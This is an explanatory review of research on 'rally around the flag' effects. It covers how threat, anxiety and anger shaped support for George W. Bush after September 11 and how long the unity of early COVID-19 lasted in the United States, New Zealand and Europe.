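The best survey evidence on threat and anxiety comes from Huddy, Feldman and colleagues' *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (2005). They interviewed 1,549 American adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. Respondents said how concerned they were about further attacks and how often they had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. Perceived threat and anxiety were correlated at 0.57, but a statistical model that treated them as separate reactions fitted the answers much better than one that combined them.

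The two reactions had opposite effects on approval of George W. Bush. The table shows how the predicted chance of approving of him changes as each reaction goes from low to high while everything else stays the same.

| Respondent | Higher perceived threat | Higher anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| White man, independent | +10 points | −8 points |
| White man, strong Democrat | +19 points | −14 points |
| Black man, strong Democrat | +30 points | −22 points |

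The effects are smaller for independents partly because about 90% of all respondents already approved of Bush. Support for military action followed the same pattern, rising by 21 points with perceived threat and falling by 14 with anxiety. Huddy and colleagues argue that anxiety reduced support because anxious people avoid risk, and the war Bush proposed could provoke more attacks on Americans.

If an attack raised people's sense of threat and their anxiety equally, the effects on approval would roughly cancel out. In the months after September 11, a sense of threat was much more common than severe anxiety. About 86% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but only 18% said the attacks had shaken their sense of personal safety "a great deal". An attack that left most people severely anxious might have produced a smaller rally, or none.

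These correlations come from single interviews, so they may partly reflect the effect of supporting the president on anxiety. Republicans were less anxious than Democrats, and Huddy and colleagues suggest that having Bush as president may have reassured them. If supporting the president calms people, his supporters will be less anxious even if anxiety has no effect on approval. The researchers did rule out the possibility that people reported bad feelings only because they opposed the American response. They interviewed the same respondents again in October 2002 and asked about feelings towards anti-American terrorists, without mentioning the response. Anxious people were still more likely to oppose a war with Iraq.

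*Power, anxiety, and conflict* (2026) reports the opposite result: people who were anxious about national security were more likely to support assertive or military policies. The studies may disagree because they define anxiety differently. "National security anxiety" includes the perception that the country faces threats, which Huddy and colleagues would have measured separately from fear.

The sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that Bush's approval rose by almost three points on average in the week after an official terror warning, and that people also thought better of his handling of the economy. A warning can make people feel threatened, anxious and angry at once, so we can't tell from this result which reaction helped Bush. But it suggests that the government can cause a small rally by reminding people of a danger.

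#### Experiments on anger

Alan Lambert and colleagues argue that anger causes rallies. *Anger drives support for wartime presidents* (2010), a release from Washington University in St. Louis, describes their experiments. They first surveyed 136 college students about Bush, war and other political subjects. In the early experiments, half the participants watched eight minutes of a CNN documentary about the September 11 attacks, while the other half solved word puzzles. Those who watched the documentary were much angrier and became more favourable to Bush and his military policies, including many who had disliked both beforehand.

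A documentary about September 11 might arouse patriotism as well as anger, so in one follow-up the researchers had participants recall any event that still made them angry, such as a break-up or a lost job. Anger about these private matters also increased support for military action. In another experiment, the researchers replaced Bush with an invented hawkish politician and got the same effects. When they separated anger from anxiety, anger raised support for the president and anxiety somewhat lowered it, which agrees with Huddy and colleagues.

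Eadeh and Lambert (2025), in *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"*, tested the idea again in three experiments with 2,395 participants. They preregistered two of the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't change them to fit the results. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes the designs. In one experiment, participants read about either a terrorist attack or food intolerance, then rated a politician who favoured a military or a diplomatic response. In another, they wrote about what angered or frightened them about terrorism, or about an unrelated topic.

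Anger was again the main emotion behind the shifts in opinion. Anger about terrorism increased support for aggressive military policies towards Islamists but not for conservative positions on abortion or big business. Lambert's earlier experiments had also found no effect on attitudes to abortion or school prayer.

The experiments are good evidence that anger can cause support for a hawkish leader, but weaker evidence that it explains real rallies, because participants gave their opinions soon after the researchers had provoked them and without hearing from opposition politicians. The narrow effects are also hard to reconcile with Willer's finding about the economy. People may judge the president more generously overall once they have rallied, even if anger only changes their views on how to deal with an enemy.

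### Do reminders of death increase support for leaders?

Terror management theory is another explanation, based on the fear of death. According to this theory, people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die by believing in a culture that will outlast them. A leader who seems to embody that culture should therefore become more appealing when people think about death.

In *Deliver Us From Evil*, Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2004) report four experiments on support for Bush. In October 2003 they gave questionnaires to 97 students at Rutgers University. Some described how thinking about their own death made them feel and what would happen to them physically when they died. Others answered similar questions about watching television. After a short delay, everyone read an essay praising Bush's policies on terrorism and Iraq and rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale.

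Students who had written about death rated their support for Bush at 4.16 on average, compared with 2.09 for those who had written about television. The two groups' moods didn't differ, so Landau and colleagues concluded that thoughts of death had increased support without making the students feel more afraid. In other experiments, reminders of September 11 also increased support for Bush, and thinking about death made people less favourable to his 2004 opponent, John Kerry.

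The first result looks too large to be credible. The writing task accounted for 55% of the variation in the students' ratings. In Godefroidt's meta-analysis, the correlation for studies of the September 11 attacks was 0.224, or about 5% of the variation ($0.224^2 \approx 0.05$). The measures differ, since Landau's students rated an essay they had just read, but it would still be surprising if two questions about death affected opinion so much more than the attacks did.

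Later attempts have mostly failed to find such effects. For *Mortality Salience, System Justification, and Candidate Evaluations* (2016), Sterling, Jost and Shrout ran four experiments, modelled on the 2004 studies, on more than 550 people about a month before the 2012 election. They found little evidence that reminders of death changed ratings of Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, or how people intended to vote. This wasn't an exact replication, because the political circumstances were different. But terror management researchers had argued that thoughts of death make charismatic leaders more appealing, and participants considered Obama, the incumbent, more charismatic than Romney, so by that argument the reminders should have helped him.

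Tests outside election campaigns also give the theory little support. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, failed to replicate the theory's standard effects in a set of studies. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated another early experiment with 128 volunteers and found no effect either.

Publication bias could explain why the older literature looked stronger. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled 64 estimates of whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. After correction for publication bias, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, so the effect may be close to zero or the opposite of what was predicted. The anger experiments and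 the survey by Huddy and colleagues deserve more weight than Landau's results.

### Does trusting the government make people feel better?

Anxious people may withdraw support from a president who wants a war and still look for someone to trust. In *Anxious Politics* (2015), the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian argue that anxiety leads people to trust whoever seems best able to deal with the particular danger. They may trust medical experts in an epidemic, or the party with the better reputation on a political issue. Anxiety would then help the president only when people think he is the right person to protect them.

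Roccato and colleagues studied whether trusting institutions helps people cope. They reasoned that people who feel they have lost control of their lives may compensate by relying on a powerful institution. They surveyed the same 1,070 Italians in May and June 2019, in April 2020 during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and in October 2020.

People whose trust in political institutions had risen more by April 2020 felt more in control of their lives at that point. Those who felt more in control reported less anxiety and anger in October. The links were small. For trust in political institutions, the indirect effect on anxiety is the product of the two steps:

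$$0.14 \times (-0.14) \approx -0.02$$

Through this route, a person whose trust rose by one standard deviation more than another's would be only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation less anxious six months later.

Even this small effect may not be causal. The researchers used only the last survey's anxiety ratings, so they couldn't tell whether the people who gained trust had been calmer all along. They measured control and the rise in trust at the same time, so feeling in control might also have led people to trust institutions. Still, the panel suggests how the negative link between anxiety and support for Bush could arise without anxiety turning anyone against him.

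### What if there is no foreign enemy?

Anger should be weaker when nobody meant any harm. In *The impact of event type and geographical proximity on threat appraisal*, people rated their anger at Wikipedia articles about terrorist attacks at an average of 3.79, against 1.53 for articles about earthquakes. Their ratings of how threatened they felt differed much less (4.39 against 3.68). A natural disaster can therefore frighten people without giving them an enemy. WashU's 2010 release applied this reasoning to that year's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and predicted that Obama would have gained little lasting approval even if he had resolved it quickly.

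People may also direct their anger at someone in their own country. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many Americans blamed the Bush administration for its slow response. In an experiment reported in *Seeing Red* (2015), researchers made some people angry and others sad before asking about the government's handling of the storm. Anger strengthened the link between being a Republican and holding partisan attitudes. Eadeh found in earlier research that anger also moved people towards liberal policies when the danger concerned health care or the environment, issues on which many people think liberals are more capable.

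The opinion-leadership account also gives little reason to expect a rally around the president after a domestic shock. Brody thought the opposition could in principle accept a president's view of a domestic crisis, but rarely would. Members of Congress have reason and opportunity to publicize their own positions on domestic policy, and even members of the president's party often disagree with him. A rally would depend on opposition leaders deciding to withhold criticism.

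Even without a human enemy, a danger can stir patriotism if people see it as a threat to the whole nation. COVID-19 threatened every country, yet people became more loyal to their own. Italians' trust in their own institutions rose between 2019 and April 2020, but their average trust in the European Union and the United Nations did not. It's less clear that a disaster in one region or an accident in one industry would have the same effect.

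People's need for security and control could raise trust after any frightening event, if some institution seems able to help. It may also produce agreement on protective measures without making the president more popular. Huddy and colleagues found that anxiety reduced support for war but had no substantial effect on support for stricter visa rules or surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans, measures that most Americans didn't see as risky for themselves. A frightened public with no enemy to attack may therefore accept precautions more readily than it would follow a leader into something dangerous.

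## How long did American unity last after 9/11?

Some kinds of unity lasted much longer than others. George W. Bush's approval took about ten months to lose half of its gain and about two years to lose the rest. Approval of Congress lost half of its gain in three months. Trust in government was close to its old level within a year. The table shows how long four kinds of unity lasted. Three of the measures use Gallup's polls, and Hetherington and Nelson collected the trust figures from several pollsters.

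| Measure | Before | Peak | Half of the gain gone | Nearly all gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Bush | 51% (September 2001) | 90% (September 2001) | July 2002 | autumn 2003 |
| Approval of Congress | about 43% | 84% (October 2001) | January 2002 | after April 2002 |
| Trust in government | 30% (March 2001) | 64% (September 2001) | between April and July 2002 | July 2002 |
| Support for sending troops to remove Saddam Hussein | 52% (February 2001) | 74% (November 2001) | June 2002 | August 2002 |

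### Approval of Bush

Bush's approval was falling before the attacks. Gallup (2001) measured it at 57% in mid-August, 55% a week later and 51% just before the attacks. It then jumped to 86%. After Bush called for a war on terrorism in a televised address, it reached 90% on 21–22 September. Moore reported in *Bush Job Approval Highest in Gallup History* that this was the highest rating in more than sixty years of polling.

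Bush's approval stayed above 80% for nearly six months and above 70% for ten, according to Gallup. By 20–22 September 2002 it was 66%. Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002) put the loss at about six points every three months. Because the loss was roughly constant in points, a straight line fits this rally better than an exponential curve. At two points a month, approval would fall from 90% to about 58% by mid-January 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush’s Approval Rates Dip in Polls* reported 58% in a Gallup poll of 10–12 January, the first reading below 60% since the attacks.

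Individual polls sometimes departed from the trend. Hetherington and Nelson cite Bush's 68% approval rating on 10 November 2002 as evidence of how long the rally lasted. But Gallup had him at 63% around the midterm elections a few days earlier, so the 68% may partly reflect the Republicans' victory, or chance.

The party figures show whose opinion changed. They all come from Gallup, and the last column is the partisan gap.

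| Date | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 89% | 53% | 28% | 61 |
| 21–22 September 2001 | 98% | 91% | 84% | 14 |
| Early October 2002 | 95% | – | 45% | 50 |
| March 2003, before the invasion of Iraq | 92% | 50% | 31% | 61 |
| 22–23 March 2003, after it began | 94% | 69% | 48% | 46 |
| 21–23 May 2004 | 89% | 40% | 12% | 77 |

Approval of Bush rose 56 points among Democrats in September 2001 and only 9 among Republicans, and a ceiling effect explains nearly all of the difference. Only 11% of Republicans had not already approved of him, so their approval could rise by at most 11 points. It rose by 9, or 82% of the possible increase. Approval rose by 38 of a possible 47 points (81%) among independents and 56 of a possible 72 (78%) among Democrats. Polls taken closer to the attacks show a similar pattern. Moore (2002), in *Bush Approval Drops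 Below 80% Level*, reports rises from 87% to 95% among Republicans, 44% to 84% among independents and 27% to 78% among Democrats, or 62%, 71% and 70% of the possible increase.

Approval can also be lukewarm. Gallup (2004) found that in early October 2001, 87% of Republicans strongly approved of Bush, compared with 40% of Democrats. Another 42% of Democrats approved, but not strongly. When the Gulf War ended in 1991, 65% of Democrats had strongly approved of his father. The younger Bush's overall rating was a point higher than his father's, but his support among Democrats was weaker, and probably easier to lose. By October 2002, he had lost 39 of the 56 points he had gained among Democrats, but only 3 points among Republicans.

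### Congress, trust and party loyalty

Congress's approval rating reached 84% in October 2001, 27 points above Gallup's previous record, set in February 1998. Jones and Carlson (2002), in *Congressional "Rally Effect" Diminishing*, tracked its fall to 73% in November, 62% in January 2002 and 57% in April. By then Congress had lost about two-thirds of its post-9/11 gain, but its approval still equalled the old record.

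The decline in trust is harder to date because pollsters disagreed. Hetherington and Nelson's series falls to about 36% by July 2002, but it combines polls from different firms. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) lists the polls separately. CBS News and the *New York Times* found that 31% trusted the government in January 2001, 55% in late October, 48% in December and 38% in July 2002. They found 38% again in early September 2002, while a Gallup poll dated two days later found 46%. The National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, recorded 55% in October 2002, 11 points more than in October 2000. The CBS and *Times* polls are the most useful because they asked the same question before the attacks and repeatedly afterwards. In those polls, most of the decline came within ten months of the attacks, but the National Election Study result is a reason not to treat July 2002 as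 a firm end date.

The same polls also show trust dividing by party:

| CBS News/*New York Times* poll | Democrats who trust the government | Republicans who trust the government |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 26% | 38% |
| October 2001 | 47% | 70% |
| September 2002 | 32% | 52% |
| July 2003 | 25% | 51% |

By the summer of 2003, trust among Democrats had fallen back to its pre-9/11 level, while Republicans had kept 13 points of their gain. The national figure had nearly returned to normal, but the gap between the parties had more than doubled.

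Americans changed their party loyalties much less. The share calling themselves Republicans reached 36% in April 2002 but was back in the low 30s by June. There may also have been a slower shift. ABC News found that 31% of Americans identified with each party in 2003, and Pew Research Center reported significant Republican gains over the four years to late 2003. But ABC describes the Republicans' rise as the end of decades of gradual growth, so it isn't clear that the attacks contributed much. Republicans later fell behind Democrats.

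### How the unity came apart

Bush's approval among Democrats began to fall before any major dispute over security. Gallup found that it had dropped from the mid-80s to the low or mid-60s by spring 2002. Moore attributed the early decline to Congress and journalists turning to other national issues, on which the parties had continued to disagree. Rosenberg (2002), in *IV. The President and 9/11*, called it "the return of politics". In Pew's polls, Bush's overall approval fell from 80% in January to 60% by the end of the summer, and his approval among Democrats fell from nearly 70% to about 40%.

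The parties then began to argue about security as well. In June 2002 Bush proposed a new Department of Homeland Security. Leading Democrats also wanted one, but disagreed with him about how much civil-service and union protection its employees should keep. The bill stalled in the Senate, and Republicans used the delay against Democratic candidates in that autumn's campaign, notably Senator Max Cleland of Georgia, who lost his seat.

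Republicans gained seats in both houses of Congress in 2002, the first time since 1934 that a president's party had done so in his first midterm. Hetherington and Nelson credit Bush, who recruited candidates, raised money and campaigned hard to make the election a vote on himself. In a CBS poll just before the election, half of voters said their opinion of Bush was deciding their vote, with 31% voting to support him and 19% to oppose him.

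Americans had agreed that the country should respond to the attacks, but this did not become a lasting agreement to invade Iraq, the other issue that autumn. In October 2002 Congress authorized Bush to use force there, with most Senate Democrats in favour and most House Democrats against. About two-thirds of Americans wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had helped the September 11 attackers. Even so, support for sending troops to remove him had fallen from 74% in November 2001 to 53% in August 2002, in Gallup polls with slightly different wording.

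When the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, Bush's approval rose from 58% to 71%. This rally was much smaller than the one in 2001, and the ceiling effect can't explain the difference, because Bush had almost as much room to gain. He won over 31% of the people who did not already approve of him, compared with about 80% in 2001. Brookings attributes the difference to a partisan split over the war, which more than nine in ten Republicans supported but only half of Democrats did.

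This second rally soon faded. In Gallup's polls, Bush's lead over an unnamed Democrat in the 2004 election grew from 3 points to 15 with the invasion, then shrank to 4 within months. Searchers did not find the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons he had cited as a main reason for the war, and American soldiers kept dying. By the autumn of 2003 his approval was back at its level before September 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating*. The capture of Saddam that December raised it from 56% to 63%, but in early 2004 it dropped quickly from 60% to 49% as the contest for the Democratic presidential nomination brought heavy coverage of the candidates' criticisms.

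By October 2004, 94% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats approved of Bush, an 83-point gap that The Vindicator's *Politics having an effect on more of everyday life* describes as a record. That month, 68% of Democrats strongly disapproved of Bush, and 57% of people voting for his opponent, John Kerry, told Gallup they would be "very upset" if Bush won.

Before the invasion of Iraq started, the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of Bush had already returned to 61 points, its size in August 2001, and the first days of the war narrowed it. These figures only partly fit the account in Gallup's *Views of Bush Reach New Heights of Polarization*, in which the attacks united the country, Iraq divided it and the 2004 campaign made the division worse. The long argument about whether to invade may have helped to reopen the gap, but much of the decline in Democratic approval came before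 that argument was prominent. Events after the invasion did more to widen the gap beyond its August 2001 size.

Bush never regained broad support. His approval was 57% in February 2005 and 40% by September, after Hurricane Katrina and with the war going badly. It fell to 25% just before the 2008 election and recovered to 34% by January 2009, when Gallup's *Bush Presidency Closes With 34% Approval, 61% Disapproval* (2009) found that 75% of Republicans approved. A December 2008 CBS News poll measured a 50-point gap between Republican and Democratic approval, much narrower than in 2004, largely because many Republicans had stopped supporting him. Only 57% of them approved in that poll.

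### Civil liberties and attitudes to Muslims

Americans agreed about the threat for longer than they agreed about Bush. In January 2002, 83% called defending the country against terrorism a top priority for the president and Congress. Pew Research Center's *Two Decades Later, the Enduring Legacy of 9/11* (2021) found that majorities of both parties usually gave the same answer over the next two decades. Support for the war in Afghanistan also lasted well after the rally behind Bush had ended. In early 2002, 83% approved of the campaign, and in 2006, when Bush's approval was below 45%, 69% still thought using force there had been the right decision.

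Agreement about the threat made people more willing to give up rights. In 1997, 29% thought the average citizen would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. That share had risen to 55% in September 2001 and was the same in January 2002. Soon after the attacks, majorities supported compulsory national identity cards and letting the CIA assassinate suspected terrorists abroad. In October 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. But 77% of people opposed letting the government monitor their own calls and emails.

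Some of these measures would have burdened other people. In one Pew survey, 29% supported putting legal immigrants from unfriendly countries in camps during a crisis, as the United States did with Japanese Americans in the Second World War, even though this would have meant detaining people who had done nothing wrong. A majority of 57% opposed the camps, so the unity of 2001 did not extend to mass internment.

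After 9/11, Americans' views of Muslim Americans improved, but suspicion of people of Middle Eastern descent also grew. The share with a favourable view of Muslim Americans rose from 45% in March 2001 to 59% in November, with similar majorities in both parties. Days after the attacks, Bush had visited an Islamic centre in Washington and said that "Islam is peace". His example may have helped, especially with Republicans, though the polls can't separate its effect from the general goodwill of those months. The share who said they had become more suspicious of people of Middle Eastern descent rose from 28% in September 2001 to 36% less than a year later, while Bush's approval was still high.

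The parties later moved apart in their views of Islam too. In 2002, 32% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats thought that Islam was more likely than other religions to encourage violence. By August 2021, 72% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats did. Between 2007 and 2017, growing shares of American Muslims told Pew that they had experienced discrimination, but growing shares also said that people had expressed support for them.

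## How long did the unity of early COVID-19 last?

The unity of spring 2020 lasted from a few weeks to about a year, depending on the country and on whom people voted for. Most national leaders became more popular as the virus spread, but Donald Trump gained little, even though American governors became much more popular.

### A rally without an enemy

The broadest study of these rallies, by Sam Yam, Joshua Jackson and colleagues, used 1,411,200 daily approval ratings of 11 heads of government and 912,048 weekly ratings of American governors from the first 120 days of 2020. According to a summary by UNC-Chapel Hill (2020), where Jackson was a doctoral student, world leaders' approval swung by an average of 14 points and governors' approval rose by 15 to 20. Competence apparently mattered little, since governors who did more testing or succeeded in slowing the virus did not get larger rallies.

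The researchers also found that approval rose as confirmed cases rose. The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky doubted this result. *COVID-19 Cases Counts, Political Support, and Cointegration* (Pepinsky 2020) explains that two things that both trend over the same period will usually be correlated, even if neither affects the other. For example, approval would also have correlated with day length, which increases every spring in the northern hemisphere.

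Pepinsky reanalysed the data from Hong Kong using changes from one day to the next. In simplified form, his model is

$$\Delta y_t = \beta\,\Delta x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \phi\,u_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the daily change in average support for Hong Kong's leader, $\Delta x_t$ is the change in the case count, and $u_t$ is an error that can carry over from one day to the next. If rising cases increased support, $\beta$ should be positive. Pepinsky found no evidence that it was.

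He tested only the Hong Kong data, using the simplest suitable model, which could miss an effect that took a week or two to appear. His criticism also does not dispute that leaders gained support in early 2020. They did, but the case counts don't show why.

### Did people rally because of lockdowns or infections?

In *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020) argue that people rewarded their governments for acting. An online survey happened to be running in Western Europe from 2 March to 3 April 2020, with a target of 1,000 adults per country. Seven of the countries began national lockdowns during that time, from Italy on 13 March to the Netherlands on 24 March. The researchers compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after it.

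After a lockdown began, the share of people intending to vote for the leader's party was about 4 percentage points higher. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were also higher, each by about 3% of its scale. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect, and people's positions on the left–right scale didn't change.

To separate the lockdown from the worsening epidemic, the researchers included both in one equation:

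$$y = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Lockdown} + \gamma\,\text{Deaths} + \psi\,T + \dots$$

$y$ is a person's support, Lockdown is 0 before the lockdown and 1 after it, Deaths is the country's official count, and $T$ is the number of days since the survey began. Only $\beta$ was clearly different from zero. Bol and colleagues concluded that people understood why lockdowns were needed and approved of the leaders who imposed them, and that there was little sign of a rally caused by the pandemic itself.

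Dominik Schraff reached the opposite conclusion in *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic* (2020), using a representative survey of Dutch households from March 2020. He argues that exponentially rising infections caused a "collective angst", and that frightened people clung to existing institutions like a lifebuoy. In the preprint, he attributes the apparent lockdown effect to a trend that had already begun.

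The two explanations are hard to separate because governments locked down when infections were rising fast. Under Schraff's explanation, trust should climb before the lockdown as people become alarmed. Under Bol's, it should jump when the lockdown starts. But a model with a straight-line time trend can mistake a smooth rise for a jump. Suppose that fear alone raises trust, and that the gains are as follows:

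| Days from the lockdown | −8 | −4 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in trust (points) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The average gain in trust is 0.5 points before the lockdown and 7.5 after it, a difference of 7. Within each half, trust rises by 0.25 points per day. The midpoints of the two halves are 12 days apart, so the trend accounts for $12 \times 0.25 = 3$ points in the model. The other 4 points appear as an effect of the lockdown, although the lockdown had no effect.

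Bol and colleagues partly guarded against such errors by assigning false lockdown dates at random 1,000 times, which almost never produced an effect. This shows that something happened around the real dates, but alarm was probably also growing quickly then. Their control for deaths doesn't settle the matter, because people die some time after they catch the virus, so a death count is a poor measure of how threatening the epidemic looks on a given day.

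Other research gives some support both to the view that lockdowns raised trust and to the view that fear of the virus did. Zoch and Wamsler (2024), in *From rally to reality*, cite one Dutch study in which announcing the lockdown substantially raised trust, and another in which fear of infection mattered more than the restrictions. Hegewald and Schraff, in *Who rallies around the flag?*, found that the Dutch rally was especially strong among older people, who were most at risk from the virus. Devine, Gaskell and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, describe evidence that Italy's lockdown increased support for leaders in countries that had not locked down. Those leaders can't have been getting credit for lockdowns they hadn't imposed, but the news from Italy may have made the danger seem real.

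Fear probably started the rally, and lockdowns probably added to it. Zoch and Wamsler cite two studies in which trust rose significantly among people who reacted to the virus with fear rather than anger. Anxiety had lowered support for George W. Bush after September 11, but he was proposing a war, while governments in 2020 were asking people to stay at home. Fear of the virus is also different from direct experience of it. Devine and colleagues report that Spaniards trusted the government less if they, a relative or a close friend had caught the disease.

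### How quickly the gains disappeared

The studies used different questions and surveyed people at different intervals, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Country and group | Measure | How long the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, opposition voters | Support for the governing party | About 29 days |
| New Zealand, opposition voters | Satisfaction with the government | About 60 days |
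| New Zealand, governing-party voters | Satisfaction with the government | At least 5 months |
| Sweden | Approval of the government | Declining between April and September 2020 |
| England | Trust in the government to control the virus | Gone by October 2020 |
| Germany | Trust in political institutions | Into early 2021 |

#### New Zealand's opposition voters

The New Zealand figures are the most precise. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* (Satherley, Zubielevitch and colleagues, 2022) draws on a national survey of more than 41,000 people that ran from October 2019 to October 2020. It compares people who answered before 23 March 2020, when Labour prime minister Jacinda Ardern announced one of the strictest lockdowns in the world, with those who answered afterwards. It also separates Labour voters from voters for the National Party, the main centre-right opposition.

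National voters' satisfaction with the government rose by 1.73 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.70 for Labour voters, who had been more satisfied to begin with. National voters' support for the Labour Party also rose, by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. Labour voters' support for their own party didn't change, probably because it was already near the top of the scale.

The published coefficients can be used to work out how fast National voters' satisfaction fell. With $t$ in hundreds of days after the announcement, the remaining gain is approximately

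$$G(t) = 1.73 - 5.77t + 5.94t^2 - 1.89t^3$$

This reaches zero at $t = 0.6$, or 60 days, which matches the researchers' estimate. It falls to half of 1.73 at about $t = 0.18$, a half-life of about 18 days. After the September 11 attacks, Democrats' approval of Bush took more than six months to lose half of its gain.

National voters' support for Labour was back at its old level by about 21 April, when the strictest rules had been in force for four weeks. Their satisfaction with the government returned to its old level around 22 May, after restaurants and shops had begun to reopen. Their rating of the economy fell from 5.27 out of 10 just before the announcement to a low of 4.05 about 66 days later, while Labour voters' rating changed much less. Both groups lived under the same national rules, so the rules alone can't explain why they differed.

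These figures may make the rally look shorter than it was. Satherley and colleagues classified people by how they intended to vote, or had voted, in the October 2020 election. A former National supporter whom Ardern won over would count as a Labour voter, leaving the National group with the people she had impressed least. Different people also answered the survey before and after the announcement, and some of the later respondents joined through a Facebook advertisement.

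Trust in politicians, however, rose immediately in both groups and was still higher five months later, even among National voters. People can apparently stop supporting a government but still trust politicians in general more than they used to.

#### Europe

According to Satherley and colleagues, Johansson and colleagues found that approval of the Swedish government rose at first and then declined between April and September 2020. The English rally ended at about the same time. In *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, Boehm, Boadu and colleagues (2023) surveyed English smartphone users eight times between October 2020 and December 2021. They say the rally had disappeared by their first survey, partly because of the news that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had broken the lockdown rules.

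Trust in the government to control the virus was lowest, at 27.7%, around New Year 2021, when cases were at their highest and a third lockdown was about to begin. By the second half of March, when vaccination was going well and restrictions were starting to ease, it had climbed to 44.0%, its highest level in the study. This rise of 16 points in under three months looks more like credit for results than a rally, because it came as the danger receded, though it was as large as many wartime rallies. The increase didn't last, and trust never returned to its level in the first wave. Trust was also very partisan. Across all eight surveys, 63% of Conservative supporters trusted the Conservative government to control the virus, compared with 18% of Labour supporters.

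Germany's rally lasted longer. Zoch and Wamsler followed 21,001 people from a national panel study who had been surveyed before the pandemic. Their trust in political institutions rose above its pre-pandemic level in 2020 and early 2021, then fell significantly in 2021/22. The survey ran roughly once a year, so it can't show the month the decline began. Local infection rates made little difference to trust, but stricter rules were associated with the later decline. If lockdowns helped start rallies in spring 2020, their effect on trust had reversed by 2021/22.

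Germany had relatively high trust in politicians before the pandemic, which may have helped its rally last. Zoch and Wamsler cite research that found a strong but short-lived rally for parties and parliament in Italy, where trust was low. Two countries are too few to show that prior trust caused the difference. Even in Germany, trust in the police and print media fell during the pandemic and took until spring 2023 to recover, according to a summary from the University of Oldenburg.

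#### Agreement about the restrictions

Public agreement on COVID-19 restrictions could outlast the first weeks of alarm. In *The Austrian Corona Panel Project*, between 66% and 73% of respondents called the restrictions adequate throughout the early crisis. Among those who disagreed, slightly more wanted stricter rules than looser ones at the end of March 2020. That balance soon reversed, and by early June 28% of all respondents thought the measures too strong or too extreme.

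Support for restrictions also weakened elsewhere. Satherley and colleagues cite a German study in which respondents at first thought the benefits of the restrictions outweighed the economic harm, but began to change their minds two weeks into the March lockdown. Spaniards were less willing to accept a long lockdown in September 2020 than in April.

The evidence on whether citizens felt closer to one another is less reliable. Ware (2024), in *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*, reviewed 100 studies and found reports of a temporary rally early in the pandemic. But researchers used "social cohesion" to mean anything from contact with neighbours to trust in politicians, so their results don't yield a single estimate of how long the rally lasted.

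### Why Trump gained so little

Outside the Beltway's *More on the Lack of a Rally Effect for Trump* describes Trump's rise in approval as very small and temporary. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because few Democrats approved of him before the pandemic. Bush also started 2001 with few Democratic supporters, but most Democrats then rallied to him.

The experiment in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic help or hurt Donald Trump's political fortunes?* suggests that Democrats did not rally to Trump at all. On 30 March, 13 April and 1 June 2020, a researcher reminded some participants of the pandemic before asking about the president. The reminder either made no difference to Democrats' support for him or reduced it. It somewhat increased independents' support on the two later dates. The experiment probably understates the pandemic's effects, because by 30 March hardly anyone needed reminding of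 it. But if Democrats had been rallying, a reminder should not have lowered their support.

The governors' gains show that Americans were not too divided to rally around a leader, even though the same people responded differently to the president. Jackson told UNC-Chapel Hill that Democratic states rallied around Republican governors as much as around Democratic ones, and that Republican states likewise rallied around governors of both parties.

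Outside the Beltway suggests two reasons: the federal government had taken little visible action, and opinions of Trump were already fixed. The first fits Bol's argument that Europeans rewarded action, since it was governors who issued the stay-at-home orders. The second fits the small size of Trump's gain, but it doesn't explain why opinions were fixed. Opinions of a president can be fixed because of his own conduct or because voters use them to express party loyalty, and these polls don't show which was true of Trump.

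Partisanship still had some effect on support for governors. Satherley and colleagues cite a study of Florida, where party loyalty weakened the rally after the state's Republican governor launched a "Safer at Home" campaign. In that sample, 83% of Democrats saw COVID-19 as a greater threat to public health than to the economy, compared with 52% of Republicans.

#### Party differences in behaviour

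The parties also disagreed early about what people should do. Bol and colleagues cite a 2020 survey experiment by Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Pepinsky, who found that Americans' support for strict confinement depended strongly on their party. Satherley and colleagues describe research in which conservatives practiced less social distancing and took fewer precautions than liberals.

Politicians' messages probably contributed to this difference. One study of legislators' Twitter posts found that Republicans wrote more about economic recovery and small businesses, while Democrats wrote more about unemployment support, housing and deaths. Both parties' posts treated the pandemic as serious but gave followers different reasons to worry. The posts alone can't show that politicians changed anyone's mind, since the politicians may have been repeating what their voters already thought.

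Evidence on stay-at-home orders is more telling. People in Republican-leaning counties complied more when their governor was a Republican than when he or she was a Democrat. If Republicans had simply cared less about the virus, the governor's party should have made no difference. But Republican and Democratic governors may have issued different orders, so the rules themselves could explain some of the gap.

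#### How exceptional was the United States?

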